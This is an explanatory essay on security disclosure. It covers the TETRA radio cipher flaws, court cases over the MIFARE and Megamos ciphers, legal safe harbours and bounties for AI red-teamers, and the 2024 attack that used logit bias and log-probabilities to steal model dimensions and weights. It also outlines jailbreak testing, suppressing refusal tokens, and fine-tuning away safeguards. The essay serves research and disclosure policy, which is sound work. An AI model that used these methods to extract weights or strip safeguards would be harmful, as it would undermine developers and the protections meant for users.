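Before TEA1 produces any keystream, it runs the 80-bit key through a short function and puts the result in a 32-bit register. The keystream then depends on that register and on frame numbers that anyone can receive. Each register value can come from 2^48 (about 281 trillion) different keys. An eavesdropper doesn't need to know which one the network uses, because they all give the same keystream.

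The arithmetic is simple:

- An 80-bit key has 2^80 possible values, or about 1.2 × 10^24.
- A 32-bit register has 2^32 possible values, or 4,294,967,296.

Meijer and colleagues tried every setting of the register in about 52 seconds, or about 83 million guesses a second, on an Nvidia GTX 1080, a gaming graphics card. At that speed, searching all 2^80 keys would take 464 million years on one card and 464 years on a million cards.

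The attacker also has to recognise the right guess. TETRA networks make this easier by sending some control messages four times in a row, each time with different keystream. The correct guess turns all four copies into the same text, which a wrong guess almost never does. The attacker only has to listen, so the radios cannot detect the attack, and it works equally well on old recordings.

A recovered register setting decrypts only one radio channel, because the network mixes some public details of each channel into the key. With settings from three channels, the researchers could work out the full 80-bit key in seven minutes, and that key is valid across the network.

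### The other four flaws

Midnight Blue announced five vulnerabilities under the name TETRA:BURST. Three of them came to light only because the researchers had the secret algorithms.

| Flaw | Severity | What an attacker can do | Visible in the public standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystream reuse | Critical | Decrypt traffic under any TEA cipher | Yes |
| TEA1's shortened key | Critical | Decrypt or forge TEA1 traffic | No |
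| No authentication of encrypted messages | High | Alter messages in transit | Yes |
| Weak encryption of radio identities | High | Identify and track users | No |
| Faulty session key | Low | Make a radio use a key of all zeros | No |

Keystream reuse matters most to police forces, because it doesn't depend on which cipher they use. A TEA cipher combines the key with the network time, so each moment has its own keystream. But radios get the time from unauthenticated broadcasts. An attacker can record an encrypted message, pose as the base station and set the radio's clock back to just before the recording. If the network has not changed its key, the radio encrypts its next message with the old keystream. Routine messages are often easy to guess, and an attacker who guesses this one correctly can recover the keystream and use it to decrypt the recorded message.

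The attacker can't control the base station's clock, so decrypting messages sent to the radio takes more work. He extends a known piece of keystream one bit at a time. He sends the radio a short message with a checksum at the end, encrypted on the assumption that the next keystream bit is 0. The radio acknowledges the message if the bit is 0 and doesn't respond if it is 1. He needs 37 known bits to start, which he can collect four at a time in much the same way.

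Meijer and colleagues tested this with a Motorola base station they had bought and modified, and recovered the keystream for any moment they chose. They did not show that an attacker could overpower a real network's signal, though they expected this to be fairly easy with a directional antenna where reception is poor.

The identity flaw is quicker to exploit. TETRA hides each radio's identity with a 64-bit value derived from the network key. An attacker who has seen three identities in both plain and encrypted form can find this value in about 2^40 steps, which took the same graphics card 16 seconds. Exploiting the session key flaw requires a radio with predictable random numbers, such as the MTM5400, which based them only on a clock. This flaw is rated low because the attack does not decrypt traffic between the radio and the real network.

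Anyone with the public standard could have found the keystream problem since the 1990s. Meijer and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that nobody did because the secret ciphers put researchers off TETRA altogether. They also point out that trying an attack on real equipment was much harder without the ciphers.

### Nineteen months of disclosure

The researchers took their findings to the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which passed them on to the parties affected.

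| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 December 2021 | Midnight Blue contacts the NCSC |
| January 2022 | First meetings with police, intelligence services, ETSI and manufacturers |
| 2 February 2022 | The NCSC distributes a detailed preliminary warning |
| October 2022 | ETSI releases a revised standard and three new ciphers, also secret |
| 24 July 2023 | Midnight Blue announces the flaws in public |
| 9 August 2023 | The embargo on technical details ends |

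The NCSC's guidelines allow six months for disclosing flaws in this kind of hardware, but this case took just over 19 months. NLnet (2023) attributes the delay to the critical work that TETRA systems do, the difficulty of repairing the flaws, and the trouble of tracking down so many manufacturers and users. The researchers first agreed to a one-year embargo, then extended it so that operators could install repairs. They went public partly to warn the operators nobody had managed to find.

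Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023) records that the source code for the recovered ciphers was released on 9 August, but Midnight Blue never released working attack programs. It also kept the full identity algorithm secret until December, at the request of some of those affected.

### ETSI's defence

On the day of the announcement, ETSI (2023) issued a statement with TCCA, the association that represents the TETRA industry. ETSI did not consider the weakness a "backdoor", because national security agencies had helped to specify the encryption and export rules determined its strength. It said it knew of no attacks on working networks. It was also pleased that the researchers had found "no weaknesses" in TEA2 and TEA3 after "extensive analysis". This overstated the result for TEA3, because Meijer and colleagues had found an oddity in it that they could not assess, and they advised against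 using it until someone had.

Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee in charge of TETRA, confirmed in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that the shortened key was a condition of export. He said ETSI would have preferred a stronger one. A separate group of ETSI cryptographers, some of whom worked for governments, had designed the ciphers. According to Murgatroyd, the committee that ordered TEA1 learned of the shortened key only when it received the cipher. He said customers were responsible for checking that a system was secure enough for them, but agreed that this was difficult with a private algorithm. ETSI's spokeswoman added that manufacturers knew about the shortened key and could have told their customers.

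That last point does little to defend ETSI, because a manufacturer that could sell a customer only TEA1 had no reason to volunteer that it was weak. Murgatroyd accepted this when the interviewer put it to him. Zero Day's *Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms* counted at least two dozen operators of critical infrastructure in the United States that used TEA1, including electric utilities, chemical plants and three international airports. So the agreements let every manufacturer's cryptographers see the true key length but kept it from the people who relied on TEA1.

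Murgatroyd also thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. Midnight Blue responded by running the attack on a laptop from 1998. Even DES, which NIST was by then replacing, had 16.8 million times as many possible keys.

Midnight Blue replied that the lack of known attacks meant very little, because nobody can detect an eavesdropper who breaks TEA1. The researchers also stood by the word "backdoor", because the step that shortens the key has no other purpose. Alich and colleagues find the term debatable, since the weakness is obvious to anyone who reads the design. Both sides largely agree that the designers shortened the key on purpose while the published key length remained 80 bits. As with GEA-1, export rules can explain the shortened key but not the published figure.

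Murgatroyd's general argument for secrecy was that governments had strongly recommended it on grounds of national security. He conceded that ETSI could publish the algorithms if it wished, but when asked why it didn't, he said he didn't know. He also played down what secrecy had hidden, saying that all the flaws except the one in TEA1 were in the open part of the standard. This is true of two of the other four flaws. Meijer and colleagues needed the secret algorithms to find the remaining two, the identity and session key flaws.

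The interviewer suggested a compromise in which independent researchers would examine the ciphers and publish their findings, while the ciphers stayed secret. Murgatroyd liked the idea. His objection was to Midnight Blue's decision to release the algorithms as well.

### What cryptographers found in TEA3

The interview drew criticism from security experts, customers and some of ETSI's own members. In November, ETSI (2023) announced that the TETRA committee had agreed in October, by full consensus, to publish all the algorithms, old and new. ETSI now argued that open scrutiny lets people find and repair flaws before a cipher is widely used, and gave AES as an example. It published the specifications in 2024.

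Murgatroyd's compromise would have missed an oddity in TEA3's S-box, a table that replaces each of the 256 possible bytes with another. Designers normally make every byte appear exactly once in the output, but in TEA3 one byte appears twice and another never appears. The two differ by a single bit, so it could have been a mistake. One cryptographer told Zero Day that it "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor" and expected a published attack within a year or so. Murgatroyd had asked British government cryptographers about it, and they told him it was not a weakness but did not explain why.

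Midnight Blue's researchers did not feel qualified to settle the matter, but because the cipher was public, nine academic cryptographers from five countries could investigate it. Alich and colleagues found that the faulty table does not by itself lose any of the key, because the cipher can still run each step backwards. They also found a previously unnoticed flaw in the 80-bit register where TEA3 keeps its key. The register ought to run through up to 2^80 states before repeating, but it splits into two 40-bit halves, one feeding the other, and repeats after roughly 2^40.

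Alich and colleagues worked out an attack that would recover about 75% of keys faster than the standard methods, but it requires the frame number fed into the cipher to be at least 32 bits long, and TETRA's is 29. They found no practical attack, so the British government's answer holds up so far, and outsiders can now see why and how narrow the margin is.

They also found an error in ETSI's specification of how TEA3 prepares the frame number, so they had to rely on the code that Midnight Blue had extracted from the radio.

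Publication also revealed weaknesses in two of the new ciphers. TEA5, TEA6 and TEA7 all take a 192-bit key. TEA6, the successor to TEA3, again has a faulty S-box, which reduces its strength by 9 bits, but this hardly matters with a key that long. TEA7, the successor to TEA1 for general use, has an effective strength of only 56 bits. ETSI had again deliberately weakened a cipher, and at first it meant to keep TEA7 secret. Buyers can now find out how strong TEA7 is before choosing it.

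### End-to-end encryption and the failed repair

In July 2023 ETSI had recommended end-to-end encryption as the remedy for TEA1. This optional second layer protects messages all the way from one radio to another, and special forces and intelligence agencies use it. TCCA, not ETSI, writes the guidelines for it, and manufacturers again supplied it under strict non-disclosure agreements. Meijer and colleagues had also suggested it as a workaround for TEA1, but said they could not vouch for products they had been unable to examine.

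They then examined one. According to their abstract for WHY2025 (2025), a hacker gathering, they were scammed over a Motorola device before they extracted the software from a popular Sepura radio. One version of its encryption used AES with a 128-bit key but reduced the key to 56 bits. If each guess took as long as it does for TEA1, a single GTX 1080 graphics card would need 28 years to try every key, and 10,000 cards would need about a day. This version is far stronger than TEA1, but a government could easily afford that many cards, and governments are the most likely eavesdroppers on special forces. Midnight Blue advised users to check whether they had the weakened version.

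Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) lists five further problems. Two of them let an attacker without the key replay end-to-end encrypted text messages or play his own voice into an encrypted call. Another is that radios accept unencrypted messages from a fake base station even on an encrypted network, whether or not the network requires authentication. Midnight Blue used this flaw to send false control messages to industrial equipment in its laboratory. In 2023, Murgatroyd had said that reading messages on a pipeline or railway was very different from sending false ones, which authentication was there to prevent.

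The researchers also tested ETSI's fix for keystream reuse and found that it did not stop the attack. Even an effective fix would have spread slowly. Some radio models will never receive an update, and one unfixed radio leaves the network vulnerable. TEA1 has no fix, because a radio with a corrected cipher could not communicate with older ones, so an operator has to update or replace every device. Most commercial users are not allowed to switch to TEA2.

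Some operators tried running two ciphers on one network, TEA1 for old radios and TEA3 for new ones. But TETRA uses the same network key for both, so an attacker can recover the key from the TEA1 traffic and use it to read the TEA3 traffic. An operator can prevent this only by switching TEA1 off completely and then replacing all the network keys. According to Alich and colleagues, many operators never change their keys.

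## Researchers without an invitation: lawsuits, terms of service and safe harbours

Midnight Blue refused ETSI's non-disclosure agreement so that it could publish its findings. The owners of two other secret ciphers went to court to stop the publication of papers that the computer scientist Flavio Garcia had co-written. A Dutch court allowed the first paper to be published in 2008, and an English court blocked the second in 2013.

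### The MIFARE Classic card, 2008

MIFARE Classic is a contactless chip card from the Dutch company NXP. Passengers in London and the Netherlands used it to pay for journeys, and Dutch civil servants used it to open office doors. The card and the reader identify each other using a secret cipher with a 48-bit key. Researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen worked out the cipher by studying the messages that cards and readers exchange.

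The cipher keeps its state in a row of 48 cells, but each bit of output depends only on the odd-numbered cells. The row shifts by one place at each step, so the even-numbered cells determine the next bit. An attacker can therefore narrow down the two halves separately, much as the attack on GEA-1 treats its registers separately. Using data from one or two attempts to log in to a genuine reader, the researchers could find the key in less than a second on an ordinary computer and then clone a card.

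The university told the Dutch government and NXP in March 2008 and planned to present the paper in October. When NXP objected, the university offered to let an arbitrator decide the publication date, but NXP declined and sued. Computable's *Krakers ov-chipkaart mogen publiceren* (2008) reports that the judge barred the researchers from speaking about their work while the case was pending. NXP argued that the paper would help criminals break into systems and travel without paying, according to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*.

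On 18 July the court in Arnhem refused to block the paper, holding that a ban would violate the researchers' freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 allows restrictions, but the judge required an "urgent and obvious threat to society", according to a press report quoted in uvasrg's *NXP Lawsuit* (2008), a page by a research group at the University of Virginia. SecureIDNews' *Dutch court denies NXP injunction* (2008) reports that the court gave a lot of weight to the publication of scientific studies in a democratic society. The court also held that any damage to NXP came from making and selling a flawed chip, not from the article.

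That last argument is a better reply to NXP's complaint about its own losses than to the concern about everyone else, because a transport company that had bought the cards in good faith could still lose money once the attack was public. NXP's director, Fred Rausch, complained in DutchNews.nl's *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008) that the article would come out before the company had had time to take extra security measures. But keeping the cipher secret was already becoming difficult. Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz had presented part of it at a hackers' conference in December 2007, after photographing the circuits inside the chip.

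### The Megamos car key, 2013

In the second case, Garcia, by then at the University of Birmingham, worked with Roel Verdult and Barış Ege of Radboud to study Megamos Crypto, a chip in car keys that lets the engine start. Volkswagen and several other carmakers used it. The chip has a 96-bit key, but on many cars anyone within radio range could overwrite it 16 bits at a time, so the researchers could guess each piece separately. This took about 197,000 attempts and half an hour. They then started cars with a device that imitated the car key.

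The researchers notified the chip's manufacturer in November 2012, nine months before they planned to present the paper. Volkswagen learned of it only in May 2013. Volkswagen and Thales, which claimed rights in the cipher, asked the High Court in London for an injunction. The IPKat's *Can you Tango with a Megamos?* (2013) reports that on 25 June Mr Justice Birss barred the researchers from publishing the unedited paper until a full trial.

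The case depended on where the cipher had come from. The researchers had extracted it from the software of the Tango Programmer, a device for making spare car keys that had been on sale since 2009. Birss accepted that they could lawfully have worked out the cipher by cutting open a chip and studying its circuits. But nobody knew how the makers of the Tango Programmer had got it. He thought Volkswagen and Thales could probably show at trial that someone had leaked it in breach of confidence, and that the researchers should have realised this.

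Birss also weighed free speech against the security of millions of cars and, unlike the Dutch court, favoured security. Volkswagen had offered to accept a version of the paper without the cipher, which he thought would still let the researchers make their main points. The researchers replied that other cryptographers could not check the work without it. The case for an injunction was also stronger because the court could lift it later but could not make a published cipher secret again.

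Both rulings were preliminary. A commentary on the Volkswagen case points out that evidence at a full trial could have changed the outcome (barnoldlaw, 2013). The parties reached an agreement instead, and the paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence missing. The injunction had delayed publication by two years. During that time, anyone with a Tango Programmer and enough skill could extract the same cipher, while most car owners did not know their keys were weak. The delay gave carmakers time to change new models, but it did little for cars already on the road, because fixing those meant replacing hardware.

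### Testing on someone else's computers

The Radboud researchers had their own cards, so NXP could try to stop them from publishing but not from experimenting. Someone who tests a hosted AI model, however, needs an account that the developer can close at any time. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, forbid customers from bypassing its safety measures, but testing those measures requires trying to bypass them.

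Developers can sue over a breach of their terms, but suspending an account is quicker and cheaper. The film artist Reid Southen and the psychologist Gary Marcus showed that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce frames from well-known films. Midjourney closed Southen's account, and closed others that he opened to continue testing. A tester who loses her account may also lose the records of her experiments, and she can't check whether the developer has fixed the flaw.

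The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids access to a computer without authorisation, adds to the legal uncertainty for uninvited researchers. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that people do not break one of its main provisions merely because they use their existing access for a forbidden purpose. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. But that policy does not bind companies, which can bring civil claims under the same law, and it may not cover someone who tests whether a model is biased.

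The other law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Software counts as a copyrighted work, so a researcher may need permission to get past a lock even if she doesn't intend to copy anything. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. One of these covers good-faith security research, but only on a device that the researcher lawfully acquired or a computer whose owner or operator agrees. She can use it to examine an AI program on her own laptop. To use it on a hosted model, she needs the agreement of the developer, who is the operator.

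### The Copyright Office's decision

In the rulemaking that ended in October 2024, supporters asked for a new exemption for research on generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council (an industry group) and a group of academics told the Copyright Office that it should cover research into trustworthiness generally, "not limited to security or safety", including tests for discriminatory or sexually explicit output (Hacking Policy Council, *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4*, 2024). Senator Mark Warner supported the idea, as did the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Office has to consult.

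The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024) lists nine panellists at the April hearing on AI research. They included representatives of film and music companies and of the bodies that license the encryption on film discs, but nobody from a frontier developer.

The Office rejected the request. Its head, Shira Perlmutter, acknowledged that the research was important but concluded that the supporters' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms. An exemption therefore "would not ameliorate their concerns", according to the rule, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzy Wilson, an official at the Office, told reporters that the decision was not a judgement on the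 research and that the matter "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

The reasoning makes sense for most tests. A customer who persuades a model to answer a request it had refused has used an account the developer gave her and sent text through the intended channel. If the developer then suspends her account, an exemption from copyright law won't restore it.

Supporters treated the refusal as a partial success. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Office clarified that common AI research techniques do not on their own violate section 1201. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, wrote in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* that this had reduced researchers' legal risk. But the clarification protects researchers less than an exemption would, because a court could read the statute differently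 and less common techniques are not covered.

On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it would recommend renewing every existing Section 1201 exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The exemption for good-faith security research should therefore continue until October 2030. The Office also grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence and opponents have until 22 February 2027. Replies are due on 22 March 2027.

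Gayed's investor newsletter *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (2026) mentions exemptions for captions, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, but none for AI research. It also quotes the Office confirming that an existing exemption lets some academics break digital locks to compile training data for AI models. Researchers at non-profit institutions therefore have clearer protection under section 1201 when they collect data to train a model than when they test one.

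### The 2024 proposal for a safe harbour

If the difficulty is that companies control their platforms, they can remove it themselves. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had joined the academics' request to the Copyright Office, published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* with Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. They asked developers for two promises, and hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

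The first promise is a legal safe harbour, in which the developer agrees not to sue a researcher who tests its model in good faith and follows its rules on disclosure. These might require her to report a flaw before publishing it, protect other people's data and avoid causing damage. The developer doesn't have to identify genuine researchers in advance, because good faith comes into question only if there is a dispute.

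The second promise, a technical safe harbour, protects the researcher's account. This is harder for a developer to keep, because automated systems that look for abuse can suspend an account within minutes, before anyone has considered whether the researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues suggested that researchers could register their projects beforehand, and that developers should explain suspensions and offer a fair appeal. They also proposed that universities or non-profit organisations decide who gets protected access, since a company might otherwise favour researchers who were unlikely to embarrass it.

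Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers and found that the existing legal promises mostly covered traditional security, such as a bug that exposes customers' data. OpenAI responded to an early draft of their paper by extending its promise to academic research on model safety, though they thought its exact scope remained unclear.

### Flaw reports and a coordination centre

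A safe harbour protects a researcher from the developer, but it doesn't ensure that her finding reaches anyone who can act on it. In 2025 Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues addressed this problem in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They borrowed heavily from software security and proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes at every major developer, and a centre to coordinate the reports.

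A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so one alarming transcript may show a rare accident or a reliable attack. Ordinary software bugs seldom raise this problem, and the report form has to account for it. Suppose a tester finds a phrase that makes a model write working code for breaking into a mail server. Her report would give the model version, date, settings, full prompts and the policy that the answer violates. It would also state how often the attack worked, say 37 times in 100 attempts, so that the developer could repeat the test and compare the rate after a fix.

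Longpre and colleagues want disclosure programmes to cover this kind of flaw as well as traditional security bugs, and want legal protection for people who report either. Some programmes would pay rewards, known as bug bounties. These give people a reason to report a flaw instead of selling it, but also let the company decide which flaws are worth looking for.

The coordination centre would pass a report to everyone whose product might share the flaw, including the many companies that build on models they did not train. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre did a similar job for the flaws in TETRA, but that process took 19 months, which would be far too slow for hosted models. A centre for AI flaws would need strong security because it would hold details of attacks that still worked against many companies' models.

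### What developers protect

Developers have since offered more money and wider programmes, though the protection remains uneven.

| Developer | Programme | Main coverage | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security bug bounty, from 2023 | Bugs in its systems, with a promise of legal protection | No rewards for ordinary jailbreaks |
| OpenAI | Biology bounties, 2025 | Jailbreaks that work across a set of dangerous biology questions | Approved applicants only, under a non-disclosure agreement |
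| OpenAI | Safety bug bounty, from 2026 | Safety flaws such as the hijacking of AI agents | No rewards for ordinary jailbreaks |
| Anthropic | Safety bounties, 2024 and 2025 | Universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that defeat safeguards across many dangerous questions | Largely by invitation or application |
| Google | AI bug bounty, from 2025 | Attacks that make its products leak data or take harmful actions | No rewards for jailbreaks or objectionable content |

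A jailbreak is a prompt or method that makes a model give an answer it should refuse. Google excludes jailbreaks from its reward programme because, it says, a one-off reward suits them badly, and it asks users to report them through the product instead. That reasoning is defensible for a single rude answer but less convincing for a method that reliably produces dangerous instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both paid for such methods.

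Anthropic's experience suggests that limiting tests to invited people can miss weaknesses. In 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a new set of classifiers. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a later version to the public for a week. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the first version refused too many harmless requests to be practical and the later one was more permissive. Still, Anthropic learned of a serious weakness within days from people it had not picked.

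Most of these programmes promise legal protection more clearly than continued account access. Their conditions can also recreate the problem Midnight Blue had with ETSI. OpenAI's biology bounties put the prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement, so a successful tester could be paid without the public learning what she had found. There is good reason not to publish a working method for extracting dangerous biology, but it doesn't apply to the fact that the safeguards failed or how long the repair took.

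In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard promise that companies can make to AI researchers. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, and waive conflicting parts of its terms of service. The standard covers AI behaviour as well as conventional bugs, which is close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted. It binds only the companies that adopt it, and only for the systems they list.

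### Who counts as a researcher

Developers object that if calling oneself a researcher were enough to prevent suspension, abusers would do it too, and developers would lose one of their main defences. In the logs, a tester who asks for a nerve agent recipe in 500 different wordings looks just like someone who wants the recipe.

This is a serious objection to protecting accounts but a weak one to the legal promise. Someone who obtained a recipe to use it would not have acted in good faith, so the developer could still sue and the police prosecute. A developer can therefore give the legal promise to everyone at little risk and limit account protection to people it has some reason to trust.

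Under independent vetting, a university or non-profit body would check a researcher's identity, plan and precautions, and the developer would then leave her account open while she followed the plan. Developers already vet some users themselves. In February 2026, OpenAI began a scheme that gives security professionals fewer restrictions on cyber tasks once it has verified their identities. This shows that vetting users is practical, though OpenAI decides who qualifies and can withdraw the access.

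Vetting can fail too. A thief could steal an approved researcher's password, and an approved researcher could misuse what she finds. Separate accounts with full logging would limit the damage, as would restricting the most dangerous subjects to specialists under closer supervision.

In a related field, the European Union's Digital Services Act has national regulators decide which researchers may get internal data from the largest online platforms, after checking each applicant's independence, funding and data security. The law gives nobody a right to attack an AI model's safeguards. It also requires applicants to belong to a research organisation, so researchers at Radboud University could qualify but a commercial firm like Midnight Blue could not.

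## What a model's public interface reveals: the 2024 extraction study and hidden reasoning

An uninvited researcher who studies a hosted model has only its public interface, whereas Midnight Blue could take a police radio apart. What she can learn depends on which settings and outputs the developer includes. In March 2024, two groups of researchers showed that they could use two ordinary settings to learn exact facts about hosted models. Developers have since withdrawn many such settings and hidden their models' reasoning, largely to prevent copying, and safety researchers have lost tools as a result.

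### Why token scores reveal a model's width

A language model passes a prompt through many layers of computation to produce a list of numbers called the hidden vector, h. The last layer multiplies h by the output matrix, W, to produce a list of scores, s = Wh, with one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of scores. In LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 8,192 numbers, while the list has 32,000, one for each token in the vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this difference in length to measure models accessible only through queries.

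For example, a toy model with five tokens has an output matrix that turns two hidden numbers, a and b, into the token scores a, b, a + b, a − b and 2a + b.

| Prompt | Hidden vector | "yes" | "no" | "maybe" | "sorry" | "sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| C | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A tester who sees the scores but not the hidden vectors can still notice that every score in row C equals the score in row B minus the score in row A. Any further prompt will also produce a multiple of row A plus a multiple of row B, because the model computes each row from only two hidden numbers. The rank of a table is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Here the rank is 2, the same as the length of the hidden vector.

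She can now predict scores she hasn't seen. If a new prompt gives "yes" a score of 5 and "no" a score of 1, the other three must be 6, 4 and 11. But she can't work out the output matrix exactly, because the scores would stay the same if the developer doubled every hidden vector and halved every number in the matrix. In general, she can recover the matrix only up to an unknown mixing of its columns.

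With a real model, rounding errors make every row look slightly independent of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard method that measures how much each independent direction contributes to the data, and looked for the point where the contributions suddenly drop to almost nothing. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 2,048 hidden dimensions, the drop came after the 2,047th direction. Their estimates were within one of the true number for five of the six open models they tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

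### From five probabilities to a full list of scores

No commercial interface that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. Its logit bias setting also let customers add a number between −100 and 100 to the scores of up to 300 tokens, for example to stop a chatbot from using a certain word.

Together, the two settings let an attacker work out any token's score relative to that of the most likely token. Suppose the most likely next token is "the", with a score of 10, and the attacker wants to find the score of "xylophone", which is 2. She adds a bias of 20 to "xylophone", which raises its score to 22 and brings it into the top five. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two scores, so she sees that "xylophone" is now 12 above "the". She subtracts the bias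 and learns that it was originally 8 below. One query can measure four tokens against "the" in this way, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt.

An attacker who wants only the hidden size needs far fewer queries, because she can ignore most of the vocabulary. For a hidden size of 2,048, a little over 2,048 tokens and as many prompts are enough, which comes to just over a million queries.

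Removing the log-probabilities does not stop the attack. The attacker can raise the bias on a token little by little until the model picks it. The smallest bias that works shows how far the token's score was below the top score. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities are available.

### What the attack recovered

Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, the only commercial ones for which they could get permission in advance.

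| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The text of the paper says the attack on the whole matrix also worked on all five models, but its results table marks three of them as not attempted, to protect the weights. The paper therefore demonstrates theft of the whole matrix only for ada and babbage, two small models that OpenAI had already retired when the paper came out.

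The output matrix is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B it would hold 8,192 × 32,000 numbers, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total. This method cannot recover the other layers because they contain steps that are not simple multiplication and addition, and these destroy the pattern in the scores. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, but they were surprised that anyone could extract exact weights from a commercial model at all. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, a theoretical paper published in November 2024, examines how much of a model can be extracted through queries alone. It covers a simplified class of language models, so its results do not show that anyone could copy a frontier model this way.

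According to the researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they had known the basic idea since 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They notified the affected companies in December and waited the customary 90 days. Google changed its interface first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both made it harder to use bias and log-probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Anthropic had nothing to fix because it had never offered a bias setting. The repair took about three months, while the TETRA disclosure took 19.

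Withholding the size of gpt-3.5-turbo achieved little, because Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had independently found the same weakness and published an estimate of 4,096 in the same month, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Their estimate was partly a guess. Their measurements pointed to between 4,600 and 4,650, but they settled on 4,096 because hidden sizes are usually powers of two and errors in the data would make the model look wider than it was. The power-of-two assumption is shaky, since the confirmed hidden size of babbage-002 is 1,536.

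### The same settings as research tools

Finlayson and colleagues thought developers should consider leaving the leak open, because outsiders could use it to check which model a company was serving. In the toy model, the score for "maybe" is always the sum of the scores for "yes" and "no". A different model would almost certainly break this rule, so the rule works as a signature. The researchers tested the idea on versions of a small Pythia model saved at successive stages of training. An output from one version fitted that version's signature and no other version's.

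A customer who records the signature can then watch for changes:

- If the scores for a fixed prompt change but the signature doesn't, the developer has probably changed a hidden system prompt or retrained only part of the model.
- If the signature changes slightly, in a way that a small correction to the matrix can explain, the developer may have used a cheap form of fine-tuning.
- If the signature changes completely, the developer has retrained or replaced the whole model.

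A safety evaluator who had tested a model before release could record its signature and later check whether the public was getting the same model. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that a signature costs about $500 for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, or $2,700 if the service spreads requests over several slightly different copies. A company that secretly resold someone else's open model could evade the check by fine-tuning the model a little to change its signature.

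Safety testers can use these settings more directly. They can use token probabilities to estimate how often rare failures occur. They can also use a bias setting to forbid the words that usually open a refusal, such as "sorry", and see whether the model then complies. If it does, its refusals depend on little more than the first few words.

Fine-tuning through a public interface has produced important findings about closed models. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the time on a selected set, an effect nobody could have found by prompting the original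 model.

Qi and colleagues showed that attackers can also use fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards. The case for restricting fine-tuning is therefore stronger than the case for hiding token probabilities, because revealing them does not change the model.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer now

According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support log-probabilities or let customers change temperature or top_p, two settings that control how randomly a model chooses its next token. Carlini and colleagues had warned that unrestricted temperature settings could also reveal the model's token scores. But testers use a low temperature to make their results easier to repeat, so this restriction affects them too.

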